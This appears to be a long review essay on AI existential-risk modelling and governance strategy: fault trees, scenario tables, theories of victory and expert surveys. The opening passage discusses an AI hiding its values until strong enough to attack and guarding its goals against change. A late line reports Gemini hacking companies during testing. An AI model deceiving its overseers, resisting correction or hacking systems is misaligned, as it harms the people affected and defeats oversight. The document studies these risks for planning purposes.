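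The dispute over containment is about whether people would notice an AI's bad values in time. Bostrom thought an AI might behave well while it was weak and attack once it was strong enough. Goertzel expected it to reveal its values before it learned to hide them. Bostrom also thought it very difficult to give an AI human values, whereas Goertzel thought this might be merely harder than teaching it most other concepts. Bostrom expected an AI to protect its existing goals from change. Goertzel thought nearly all superintelligent minds might come to share certain values, though people might find some versions of those values abhorrent.

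Small disagreements about individual probabilities become large ones when the probabilities are multiplied. If one expert puts each of the three probabilities at 80% and another puts each at 40%, their results at the top of the tree are 51% and 6%, an eightfold difference. (These figures are invented, and Baum and colleagues also offered theirs mainly as illustrations.) When they applied the model to AI confinement, they found that the best strength of confinement depended on how well people could evaluate an AI's values compared with how well they could give it good ones. A planner who only had "confine the AI" on a list wouldn't know to investigate those two abilities.

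### What later models kept and dropped

Later researchers still traced routes to a catastrophe but dropped the assumption that one AI must dominate the world. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) mapped the hypotheses and disagreements in debates about AI catastrophe, using software that can take probability estimates. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, part of the same project, kept the outcome in which one AI or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage. It added a second outcome, in which AI systems gradually gain influence without any of them gaining such an advantage, and which confining a single superintelligence would do little to prevent.

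Newer models are also more quantitative and rely less on takeoff. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, focus on people using AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control. One method they compare divides a typical attack into steps and estimates the existing risk from past data. Experts then use AI test results to judge how much an AI would help at each step. This gives a range for expected annual damage, and a planner can look for the step where a defence would help most.

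The other method uses a Bayesian network, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines as a graph of the probabilistic relationships among variables. A Bayesian network resembles an influence diagram without the decisions. Defences can be nodes, so a modeller can include the balance between attack and defence. Fault trees are still an option, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

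### Convergence's diagram of paths to catastrophe

In 2020, Convergence Analysis published causal diagrams by Aird that cover many dangers at once. Each node is a step towards existential catastrophe, and an arrow between nodes means one step can lead to the next. A green arrow links an intervention to the step it targets. The intervention makes that step less likely, or changes how it happens so that the next step becomes less likely.

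For a dangerous technology, the longest path begins when researchers develop hazardous information, such as how to make a new pathogen. The information spreads, someone uses it, and the first harm occurs. Civilisation then collapses and never recovers. Aird added three shortcuts: the information's developers may use it themselves, an accident during the research may cause harm directly, and the harm may lead to existential catastrophe without a distinct period of collapse.

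There are therefore three ways to reach the first harm and two ways to get from there to catastrophe, so there are six complete routes. Counting them, which Aird didn't do, shows how much of the diagram an intervention covers.

| Intervention | Step it targets | Routes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Steering researchers away from risky projects | Developing the information | 6 of 6 |
| Norms against publishing dangerous details | Spreading it | 2 of 6 |
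| Restricting access to equipment | Using it | 4 of 6 |
| Safer laboratories | Accidents during research | 2 of 6 |
| Developing treatments faster | Harm spreading after the first case | 6 of 6 |
| Seed banks | Recovery after a collapse | 3 of 6 |

The count doesn't reflect how likely each route is, so safer laboratories could still be the best choice if most of the danger comes from accidents. But it helps a planner notice when a seemingly balanced set of interventions leaves a route unblocked. For example, publication norms, equipment controls and seed banks would not help if a laboratory accident led straight to extinction.

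Aird's full diagram adds natural disasters and other risky human actions, such as a nuclear war in which new technology plays little part. These dangers begin differently but may look similar once the harm has started. The diagram therefore shows why refuges could help with several of them, while laboratory safety helps with only one kind.

### A map of where the world is heading

Aird's diagram doesn't measure how close the world is to any step. Shovelain and Kristoffersson tried to add such a measure in *State space of x-risk trajectories*, another Convergence article from 2020. They drew the world as a point on a graph. In their example, the horizontal axis is the distance from a future with "unfriendly" AI, which is an existential catastrophe. The vertical axis is the distance from a future with "friendly" AI, in which humanity is permanently safe. The point moves along a path as these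 distances change, and an intervention changes the path. Once either distance falls below zero, the outcome is permanent.

This makes it possible to ask whether an intervention is enough, given where the world is now. Suppose, with invented units, that the world is 100 units from friendly AI and 10 from unfriendly AI. A research programme brings friendly AI 8 units closer each year and unfriendly AI 1 unit closer. Unfriendly AI arrives after ten years, when friendly AI is still 20 units away, even though the programme seems to do far more good than harm. If the world had started 20 units from unfriendly AI, the same programme would have reached friendly AI first, with unfriendly AI still 7.5 units away. A commenter on the article worked out that, in the first case, research should bring friendly AI closer more than ten times as fast as it brings unfriendly AI closer.

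Shovelain and Kristoffersson thought the graph would help researchers find exactly where they disagree. Two people might agree about what a research programme does but disagree about whether it is enough, because they place the world at different starting points.

Shovelain and Kristoffersson suggest measuring distance in hours of work, bits of information, computing time, calendar time or probability, but they don't choose one. They admit that the model won't do much good unless somebody calibrates it or combines it with more applied work. Until then, people can use the graph to locate a disagreement about distance but not to settle it.

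### Missing branches

If a diagram leaves out a route to existential catastrophe, it can't show where interventions would act on that route. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a route that Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political systems until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Aird's diagrams also leave out slow catastrophes and futures in which humanity survives but never fulfils its potential.

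Barrett and Baum's main safeguard was to add an "other" node to many branches. This keeps a branch logically complete, but a planner can't work out how to prevent an event with no description. The node also doesn't help when the missing route leads to a different top event. Even Barrett and Baum drew different routes for different purposes. Their companion chapter has a simpler tree in which people build a superintelligence without a seed AI.

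Jackson and colleagues reply that incomplete models can serve as lower bounds on the risk. They consider such models useful for finding the main known routes and comparing interventions, but less suitable for showing that a system is safe. However, an incomplete model can also distort comparisons. If an equally dangerous virus has a 15% chance of emerging from nature, the total risk in the invented tree is 27.5%. Halving the chance that a laboratory makes the virus then lowers the total to 21.3%, a reduction of less than a quarter.

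A diagram that includes every possible branch can be hard to read. Turchin commented on Aird's post that he had this problem with a causal map he once drew of all global risks, which had many densely connected elements. He thought people understand maps with fewer than ten elements better. But a short diagram can look complete when it isn't, and psychologists have found that people easily miss that branches have been removed from a fault tree.

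### Dependence between causes

Multiplying probabilities is only reliable if each one takes the earlier conditions into account. Suppose each of Barrett and Baum's six conditions has a 50% chance of holding. The chance of catastrophe is 1.6% if they are independent, but 50% if they always hold or fail together. Under an OR gate, a shared cause lowers the total, as overlap did for Turchin's plans. In the virus tree, the three complete routes have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 1%. All three need the same virus, so the correct total is 14.7%, slightly below the 15.4% obtained by treating them as independent.

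Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, an assumption that can rarely be justified. For instance, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. But modelling every relationship takes a lot of work, since six quantities have 15 pairs and ten have 45. A Bayesian network can represent the dependence explicitly, but a node with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. These extra probabilities can be too uncertain to be worth including. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a strong practical case for using fewer quantities. Giving an important shared cause its own node, as in the virus tree, also helps.

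### False precision

Barrett and Baum's original model contained no probabilities because they thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They still wanted someone to estimate them carefully, so that people could compare interventions. In the companion chapter, they respond to doubts about such estimates by pointing out that the most useful result of a risk model is often the understanding and discussion that come from building it. They also warn against averaging the estimates of experts who start from different fundamental assumptions, because the average hides why the experts disagree.

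Jackson and colleagues warn that a detailed model based on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. One remedy is sensitivity analysis, changing an input to see how much the result changes. In the virus tree, any theft risk between 0% and 4% gives a total between 14.0% and 15.4%, so a planner can leave that estimate rough and spend the time estimating the chance that a laboratory makes the virus.

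They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage but rank the interventions the same way, and a planner who only has to choose between interventions can use that ranking. Nobody can test the ranking against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. Models may also agree because they omit the same branch, so agreement is better evidence when different groups have drawn the routes independently.

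## Combining interventions into whole strategies

A planner can use a fault tree to see which event each intervention would prevent. In the four-component model, however, planners combine interventions before ranking them.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten interventions make 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty sets (2¹⁰ − 1, because each intervention can be in or out). A planner carrying out four of the ten, one after another, has 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible sequences. The 831 measures in MIT's database make 344,865 pairs. At a minute per pair, a researcher working 40 hours a week would need almost three years to check them.

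### Pairs worth more or less than their parts

Suppose that health authorities can stop an outbreak only if they detect it early and also produce a vaccine quickly. At present they have a 20% chance of managing each, independently, so they stop 4% of outbreaks. One programme would raise the chance of early detection to 80%, and another would do the same for fast vaccines. (All these figures are invented.)

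| Programmes | Outbreaks stopped | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – |
| Detection | 16% | 12 points |
| Vaccines | 16% | 12 points |
| Both | 64% | 60 points |

The two programmes gain 60 points together, but the gains from running each alone add up to only 24. Suppose a stockpile of masks would add 15 points whatever else is funded, and a funder can afford two of the three options. If the funder scores each option separately, they will choose the masks and either programme, and gain 27 points instead of 60.

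Other pairs are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a company that sells DNA could catch 60% of malicious orders by examining the requested sequence, and 60% by checking the customer's identity. If the two checks are independent, together they catch 84%, so the second adds only 24 points. If they catch exactly the same orders, the second adds nothing. Interventions generally increase each other's value when success requires both, and reduce it when either would be enough.

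Some pairs of interventions also conflict, and then the order matters. A public campaign that denounces a government could end confidential talks with it or prevent them from starting. If the talks come first and fail, the campaign can still follow.

### Zwicky's box

In the late 1940s, Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed a method for handling large numbers of combinations. He used it to classify astronomical objects and to design jet and rocket engines. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) draws on some 80 published articles to show the method's later uses, from engineering to policy and creative writing.

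The planner breaks a problem into separate questions, or parameters, and lists the possible answers, or values, for each. A configuration takes one value from every parameter. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) illustrates this with Sweden's bomb shelters, which came under scrutiny when the Cold War ended. The parameters included who should get shelters, where, and of what quality. The full model had ten parameters and more than 500,000 configurations. Even a simplified version with six parameters had 2,304.

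Analysts compare the values two at a time and ask whether each pair can coexist, which spares them from examining every configuration. For example, giving everyone the same quality of shelter contradicts building shelters only in the largest cities, so they discard every configuration that contains both. The simplified model takes 201 comparisons. This method saves more work on larger problems, because each new parameter multiplies the number of configurations but only adds to the number of pairs.

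Decision analysts use a similar layout called a strategy table. They list the main decisions and the options for each, then build a strategy by picking one option per decision. They usually start from a theme, such as "stay ahead of rivals", and pick the options that suit it. This gives them a handful of distinct strategies to compare. Zwicky's method instead removes the impossible combinations and examines all the rest.

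The table below is an invented example for AI policy. It has five choices with three values each, so it allows 3⁵ = 243 strategies but only 90 pairs of values from different choices.

| Choice | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Who builds the most advanced AI | Competing companies; one national project; one international project |
| Limit on capability | None; a pause when tests show danger; a fixed ceiling |
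| Access to finished models | Anyone can download them; customers use them on the developer's servers; governments only |
| Who checks safety | The companies themselves; a national regulator; international inspectors |
| First use of public money | Research on alignment; defences against misuse; tracking of AI chips |

Five of the 90 pairs look inconsistent. Companies can't check their own work if a national project has replaced them, or if an international one has. A single country's regulator is unlikely to have authority over an international project. Companies that check themselves are unlikely to respect a fixed ceiling. A national project that exists to stay ahead of other countries won't let anyone download its models. Excluding these five pairs removes 108 strategies and leaves 135.

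Planners can easily strike out too many pairs. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) warns mainly against ruling out a pair whose values conflict only through some third value. In the AI example, a fixed ceiling conflicts with self-checking, but companies could still compete beneath a ceiling that inspectors enforce. A planner who also strikes out the pair of competing companies and a fixed ceiling loses 18 workable strategies.

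Ritchey distinguishes pairs that are logically contradictory, pairs that experience shows to be impossible or very unlikely, and pairs that someone finds undesirable. Analysts should keep the undesirable pairs at first, so that they learn what is possible before judging it. Turchin's row of "bad ideas" shows how hard it is to separate these judgements.

Comparing pairs also misses conflicts among three or more values. A government might be able to afford any two of three plans but not all of them. A consistency check doesn't measure synergy either, so it would have passed both the pair of vaccine programmes and the pair of overlapping DNA checks without showing which pair was worth more.

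### Choices and circumstances

A planner can choose some values in such a table but not others. Heads of government can choose whether to found an international AI project, while a small charity has to plan for both possibilities. Convergence Analysis makes this point in a post on scenario planning, a family of methods that test strategies against several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. It recommends these methods for AI because neither AI experts nor forecasters have predicted the field reliably.

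A small set of scenarios is easy to work through. Convergence creates nine by combining three levels of difficulty for technical safety with three timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. In these timelines, AGI arrives soon, in about 20 years, or at neither time. The two factors have to be considered together because someone might prefer later AGI in general but still want it sooner if safety turned out to be easy.

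Larger sets force planners to simplify. Convergence describes a study of European competition law in which Hua and Belfield used five variables, giving 486 combinations. They assessed the law against one variable at a time, which was manageable but hid any effects of combining variables. Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables and 15,116,544 possible scenarios. They surveyed experts about each variable and used Zwicky's method to find four scenarios that captured clusters of the answers. Convergence warns that these four scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. They would probably omit a future that no expert expected, although preparing for surprises is a major reason to use scenarios.

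Scenarios also multiply the work. The 135 strategies left in the invented table, tested in nine scenarios, would need 1,215 assessments. Most researchers who compare whole strategies for AI have therefore started with just a few.

### Theories of victory

In 2024, Convergence Analysis proposed choosing strategies by working backwards from the desired outcome. This means developing a "theory of victory", which combines an "endgame", in which the existential risk from AI is negligible and stays so, with a strategy for getting there. Convergence compares this to chess, where a beginner may find it easier to learn one sound arrangement of pieces than to memorise every opening trap.

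An endgame should be secure for a very long time and leave humanity free to change course. A strategy should be plausible and specify what people should do, which rules out hoping for a lucky technical barrier. The whole theory, endgame and strategy together, should also work in all the plausible scenarios. It will probably be a set of conditional plans, such as one strategy if AI advances slowly and another if it advances fast.

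Convergence suggests that an endgame should be expected to last several hundred or several thousand years. Even an endgame that meets this standard by lasting 1,000 years on average has about a 10% chance of failing within a century if its yearly risk is constant. In its post on scenarios, Convergence also wants the yearly risk to keep falling, which would solve this problem.

It discusses three theories, which it took from existing proposals and compared with early plans for controlling nuclear weapons.

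| Theory | Endgame | Strategy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Nobody develops AI beyond a set threshold | International agreement and tight control of AI chips | The strong military and economic reasons to build advanced AI |
| AI leviathan | One well-controlled AI, or an agency that uses one, stops anyone else from building dangerous AI | The first developer imposes it, or several developers agree to create it | A mistake in its design could be permanent |
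| Defensive acceleration | Defensive uses of AI stay ahead of offensive ones | Governments fund defensive technology and restrict offensive technology | Nobody can always tell in advance which kind a technology will be |

The moratorium resembles the hope of some physicists in the 1940s that a world government would control the atomic bomb. The leviathan resembles the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal that the United States use its brief monopoly on the bomb to impose disarmament on other countries. Defensive acceleration has no nuclear counterpart, because a nuclear weapon can deter another but can't stop one already on its way.

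Convergence assesses each theory qualitatively and declines to choose between them. It asks people in AI governance to state which theory they favour, because groups that don't may undermine each other without knowing it. Until one theory is clearly better, Convergence suggests prioritising interventions that help several, such as making the public more aware of the risk. It also thinks defensive acceleration may work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

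One of its comparisons is mistaken. Convergence claims that a leviathan isn't worth building if the first transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a leviathan. The chance of bad goals should instead be compared with the chance that the moratorium fails. If the chance of bad goals is 30% and the chance of a successful moratorium is 20%, Convergence's rule favors the moratorium, even though the leviathan would turn out well 70% of the time and the moratorium only 20%. Even the corrected comparison assumes that both kinds of failure are equally bad and that a leviathan with good goals carries no other danger.

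### Four courses and 400 questions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, worries mainly that superintelligent AI will escape human control. Two members of its governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four courses that the world could take:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them.
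- **US National Project:** the US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** companies continue with little government interference, much as they did when the paper appeared in May 2025.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** great powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

They built these courses partly from other people's writing. One course, the National Project, draws on stories by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. They found many earlier descriptions vague and warn that they may have misrepresented some. They then rated each course on four risks.

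| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

Barnett and Scher openly prefer the halt and call the other three courses reckless. In their table, the halt is at least as good as every alternative in every column, so a reader who cares only about war and a reader who cares only about misuse would both accept it. Anyone who disagrees has to dispute the ratings or the chance of achieving a halt.

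The ratings describe what each course would be like if the world managed to follow it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% under a halt, 40% under a national project and 60% under Light-Touch, and that any failed attempt ends in Light-Touch. The overall risk is then 50% for an attempt at a halt with a 20% chance of success, and 46% for an attempt at a national project with a 70% chance. The halt becomes the better choice once its chance of success exceeds 28%. Barnett and Scher say they considered how likely each course was, and they list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, but they give no probabilities.

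In an appendix, they list the assumptions that would change their minds if proved wrong. They assume that a long halt is politically and technically possible, that alignment is hard, and that defence will often fail against AI-assisted attacks, especially biological ones. They reject defensive acceleration because of the last assumption, whereas Convergence considers that strategy secure if it succeeds.

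The paper's other purpose is to derive research questions, and it contains about 400. For each course, Barnett and Scher ask what would make it possible, what its main difficulties are, how people could reduce them or move to a safer course, and what a successful end would look like. A halt, for example, requires governments to know who has large numbers of AI chips and what those chips are doing, so the questions include how to monitor chips, how to respond to an emergency, and how to restrict AI work that needs few chips.

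Barnett and Scher star the questions they consider especially important and show which courses each one is relevant to. Trends in the computing power that advanced AI requires matter for all four courses. Research on how to stop dangerous AI from spreading would help both a national project and a halt. A funder who is unsure which course the world will take can start with these shared questions, even without sharing Barnett and Scher's preference for a halt. They concede that the halt is unfinished as a strategy and leave open how AI development would resume, perhaps through a single international scientific project.

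### Which strategy to try first

The order of strategies is central to *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin and colleagues, 2024). Martin and colleagues derived three strategies from a literature review and discussions with experts. They describe these as close to Convergence's theories of victory but more concrete. Cooperative Development uses regulation to give trustworthy developers an advantage and spreads defensive AI widely. In Strategic Advantage, the US or its allies take over AI companies and race ahead. A Global Moratorium slows or pauses the most advanced AI work.

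They compare the strategies by how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. Cooperative Development does best when alignment is easy or there is a lot of time. Strategic Advantage becomes more attractive when transformative AI is less than five years away and alignment isn't too hard. A moratorium is best when alignment is very hard, unless there is plenty of time. It may also be necessary if transformative AI is extremely close, even when alignment is easy.

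These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts out indifferent between them. Martin and colleagues admit that the second assumption is unrealistic. They make Cooperative Development their own default because they think it carries the fewest dangers of its own and is the easiest to abandon.

| Starting strategy | How easily it can change |
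|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | To either of the others; a moratorium would follow from gradually stricter controls |
| Strategic Advantage | With great difficulty, because the race damages trust between countries |
| Global Moratorium | To Cooperative Development, perhaps; to Strategic Advantage, almost certainly not |

If chips keep improving during a moratorium on AI research, lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI capability, as developers run new methods on much faster hardware. Limiting chip production as well would reduce this danger, so whether the two strategies work well in sequence depends on whether the moratorium includes such limits.

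The ability to switch can outweigh a strategy's other merits. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or very hard, and people find out in time to change course. With invented figures, Strategic Advantage has an 80% chance of a good outcome if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard, which averages 45%. Cooperative Development has a 70% chance if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, people can switch to a moratorium with a 50% chance, so the average is 60%. If they couldn't switch and had a 20% chance in the hard case, the average would be 45%, the same as for Strategic Advantage.

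The recommended strategy can change as time passes, even if the forecast stays the same. Someone who expected transformative AI in 2030 had about six years left in 2024, which Martin and colleagues call a moderate timeline. By late 2026, the same person has about four years left, a short timeline. If alignment is moderately hard, this shift changes the recommendation from Cooperative Development to Strategic Advantage or a moratorium.

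### Fourteen perspectives and a blank

In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI governance, tried to map the views behind such strategies. Each view, which he calls a perspective, combines assumptions about technology and politics with a theory of victory, historical analogies, intermediate goals and near-term actions. A perspective is broader than a strategy because it includes the beliefs that would justify one.

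Maas identified 15 perspectives from years of research and more than two years of conversations. They include "Partisan" (help a chosen developer win the race safely), "Coalitional" (create a joint programme to prevent a race), "System-changing" (transform society first) and "Skeptical" (wait and see). The fifteenth, "Perspective X", is a reminder that he may have missed something entirely different. It serves the same purpose as Barrett and Baum's "other" nodes.

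Maas roughly compared the perspectives by how optimistic their supporters are about technology and about governance. A commenter objected that this layout seemed to assign one correct perspective to each combination of views, when people with the same level of optimism can reasonably favour different strategies. Maas agreed that the format had many drawbacks and thought a scatterplot would be much better.

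Another commenter identified with ten of the perspectives and wanted the community to pursue more or less all of them. Maas agreed that people could combine several and that a portfolio was probably best under uncertainty, but pointed out that some perspectives would conflict. For example, anticipatory work involves talking to policymakers explicitly about AGI, which some people with other perspectives would rather avoid. Supporting one developer could also undermine efforts to build a coalition.

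When someone asked for his own preferences, he gave them reluctantly and called them weakly held.

| Circumstances | Perspectives that Maas favours |
|---|---|
| Default | Exploratory (do more research); Prosaic Engineering (improve alignment tools on existing systems); Path-setting (use today's AI rules as precedents); Adaptation-enabling (keep institutions flexible); Network-building; Environment-shaping (improve institutions and norms) |
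| Very little time, but a reasonable chance of alignment | Anticipatory (make policy for transformative AI now); Pivotal Engineering (align the first AGI, then act decisively against unsafe systems) |
| Almost no chance of alignment | Containing (delay AGI or prevent it) |

Maas thought that his background in international law probably biased him towards regulation, and that his uncertainty made him wary of drastic steps that are hard to reverse.

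Checking this table pair by pair reveals a possible conflict in the second row. Maas earlier listed some versions of Pivotal Engineering among the approaches whose supporters would rather not discuss AGI openly with policymakers, but here he pairs it with Anticipatory work, which depends on such discussion. The combination may still work if the engineers accept the publicity. It would be better to settle this in advance than when very little time is left.

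Maas planned a detailed post on each perspective, but a reader later noted that the series seemed to have stopped after the second post. Maas replied that he was turning it into a long report. His later literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, maps many policy proposals but doesn't compare or rank them, and he estimates that it covers at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions.

### End states or lists of actions

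Planners who start from an end state seem to find different options from those who start from a list. Two of Convergence's three theories depend on controlling AI development worldwide, but MIT's taxonomy has no subcategory for agreements between countries. Someone who started with a moratorium, though, might never think of shareholder activism, insurance law or the film industry, all of which are in Maas's review. He notes that the television film *The Day After* helped motivate Cold War arms control efforts.

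The explanation lies partly in the direction of search and partly in the sources. MIT's were narrower than those of Maas, who found many proposals for treaties, pauses and international research centres. A long list from varied sources can therefore contain most of the pieces of a moratorium, but it is less likely to show that they depend on each other. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, for example, and chip tracking achieves little unless someone acts on violations. Working backwards from the end state makes it easier to see when a piece is missing. In the outbreak example, it would have led the funder to buy detection and vaccines together.

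When strategists start from the end, strict criteria for the end state can also exclude useful temporary arrangements. Convergence Analysis rejects nuclear deterrence as an endgame because deterrence relies on leaders behaving rationally, though it acknowledges that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A commenter suggested a similar balance between a few AI powers as another theory of victory, and someone replied that it would collapse within a few years as AI advanced. Even if it did, those years could help people who are trying to negotiate a halt. Barnett and Scher include this kind of balance as Threat of Sabotage and ask how it could turn into a cooperative agreement.

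The small sets of end states are also less independent of each other than they appear. Martin and colleagues knew Convergence's theories when they described their own strategies, and Barnett and Scher cite Martin and colleagues as some of the most similar earlier work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they cover the main possibilities than it would be if the three groups had worked separately.

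Researchers could separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of the sources by giving several groups the same documents. Half the groups would work backwards from end states and half would start by listing actions, and the researchers would then count the options that only one half found. Ritchey describes similar trials in which different groups checked the same table for consistency and then met to discuss where their judgements differed.

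## Choosing AI work from a list: an expert survey and a commissioned review

A foundation supports a theory of victory by funding work towards intermediate goals, such as better tracking of AI chips, so it has to decide which goals deserve money. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021), Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, complained that nobody knew. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, who agreed on very little and were divided even on whether faster progress in AI would raise or lower existential risk. Clearer goals would have let him fund anyone who pursued them well, including people with no particular interest in the distant future.

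Muehlhauser warned that research on this question was very hard. A commenter called weeatquince, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, suspected that almost nobody had tried it, because a serious attempt would at least have listed the plausible goals and weeatquince had seen very little of that. One example the commenter gave was the goal of ensuring that people with influence over AI governance are well equipped to make good decisions. This goal led to specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI, and weeatquince doubted that other people worried about the long-term future would object.

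Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. There was no consensus even on goals like weeatquince's, which some people thought would make little difference.

Newcomers can't use a private list, add to it or argue with it. Public lists were slow to appear. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023), Aird said his team was collecting policy ideas for the US government in one database. He found it odd that nobody had done this before, and said the field was so small that no one had got to it.

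### Asking 229 people about 53 goals

Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities to survey people in the field. In October and November 2022, MichaelA and MaxRa sent the survey to 229 people they had reason to think knowledgeable, and 107 (47%) answered. In the main part, they asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and which goals they would add. They also asked respondents for their theory of victory, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, and the date by which they expected transformative AI.

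The survey received 107 answers, which is a lot for such a small field. Aird guessed in 2023 that his team of about eight people made up a tenth of the field. A more likely weakness than sample size is that the respondents had similar backgrounds. Aird put the field's median age at about 26, and said that many people who care about AI risk lack detailed knowledge of some important subject, such as AI or geopolitics. He was describing the field in general, so the respondents may have been more experienced.

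The question also doesn't make respondents choose between goals, so someone can welcome funding for all 53. A funder who can afford only five would learn more by asking each respondent to divide an imaginary 100 million dollars among all 53.

An average rating can also hide a disagreement about theories of victory. Aird pictured the planning as a tree in which the planner gives each theory a weight, works out how much each goal would help or harm that theory, and then looks for actions that serve the best goals. The weight depends on more than the theory's chance of success, because a theory might be likely to succeed without anyone's help.

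Some goals help one theory and harm another. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China. Aird thought this probably helped the theory in which the US and its allies prevent unsafe AI, and probably harmed the theory in which many countries do so together, because it raised tensions. He acknowledged that the restrictions might also give the US more leverage in negotiations. Hardware for tracking chips would be useful under both theories.

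Suppose, using invented scores on a scale from −3 to 3, that tracking scores 2 under either theory, while export controls score 3 under the US-led theory and −2 under the multilateral one. A planner who weights the theories equally gets 2 for tracking and 0.5 for export controls. A planner who puts 90% on the US-led theory gets 2 for tracking and 2.5 for export controls, which reverses the order. The planners agree on each goal's value under each theory, so their rankings differ only because they weight the theories differently. The survey asked people about both goals and theories, so anyone with the individual answers could check how many disputes about goals arise this way.

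### The sharing policy and its costs

The post announcing the survey gave no results. Readers had to request access to a folder, and the authors expected them to follow a policy on sharing information from the report. When a commenter asked why the findings weren't in the post, Aird pointed to a section of the report that explains the policy. According to MichaelA and MaxRa's comment thread, he opened the folder to anyone with the link in July 2023, though the policy still applied. He did so because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and he had reached the limit on how many people he could share a folder with individually.

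Aird discussed some of the findings on Hear This Idea. Respondents gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. By comparison, he put the answer from a large survey of machine learning researchers at about 2060. He also described five leading theories of victory, in no particular order, drawing on the survey report and on his wider knowledge:

- many countries jointly monitor AI development and enforce limits on it
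- the US, probably with allies, uses its influence to prevent unsafe AI
- the leading companies put safety first and coordinate, and their practices later become formal standards and law
- one company builds an aligned AI that is only just capable enough to end the immediate danger
- humanity muddles through with many overlapping safeguards and adaptable institutions

All five need a great deal of alignment research.

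The policy's main drawback is that it hinders public debate. A researcher who wants to dispute a rating in print, or to show that opinion has moved since 2022, must first work out what the policy lets them repeat. By contrast, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett and colleagues, 2023) made public the complete results of a survey that asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. Of those experts, 51 answered. *New Survey*, a summary of the paper by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported overwhelming support for many practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. The complete results also let anyone see which statements left respondents unsure, such as the one on enterprise risk management, and ask whether those statements were clear.

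Policy goals call for caution. On the podcast, Aird listed ways in which work on AI risk can backfire. For example, it can make an idea partisan, so that half the public opposes it whatever its merits, or draw attention to something dangerous that is already public but little noticed. He was talking about the field as a whole, but opponents could use a published ranking to brand the most popular goals as one movement's agenda.

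The ratings carry more of this danger than the list does. One stated purpose of the survey was to broaden the range of options people consider, and readers need only the 53 goals for that. The authors could have published the goals freely and applied the restrictions only to the ratings. A reader exploring the field praised the list for showing how much there was to do, and two training programmes assigned the report to newcomers.

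### How the list aged

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just as the survey was finishing. Aird later warned that this and other events had changed the field so much that readers might find odd omissions in the report. He thought it still worked as an overview, and said his team might run a follow-up in a year or two.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The bills cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI, so sorting them is now a substantial task. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses systems for registering and identifying autonomous AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the legal research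 organisation LawAI, proposes a deal on the pace of AI development. Its case for slowing down includes the disclosure that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing.

Any of these would have been hard to describe as a specific project in 2022. A broad goal stays relevant for longer. One of the podcast's examples of an intermediate goal is better monitoring of large computing clusters around the world, which would help countries verify compliance with a deal of the kind LawAI wants. But a broad goal gives less guidance. A funder who read "help legislators" in 2022 would not have guessed that legislators would soon face a thousand bills a year.

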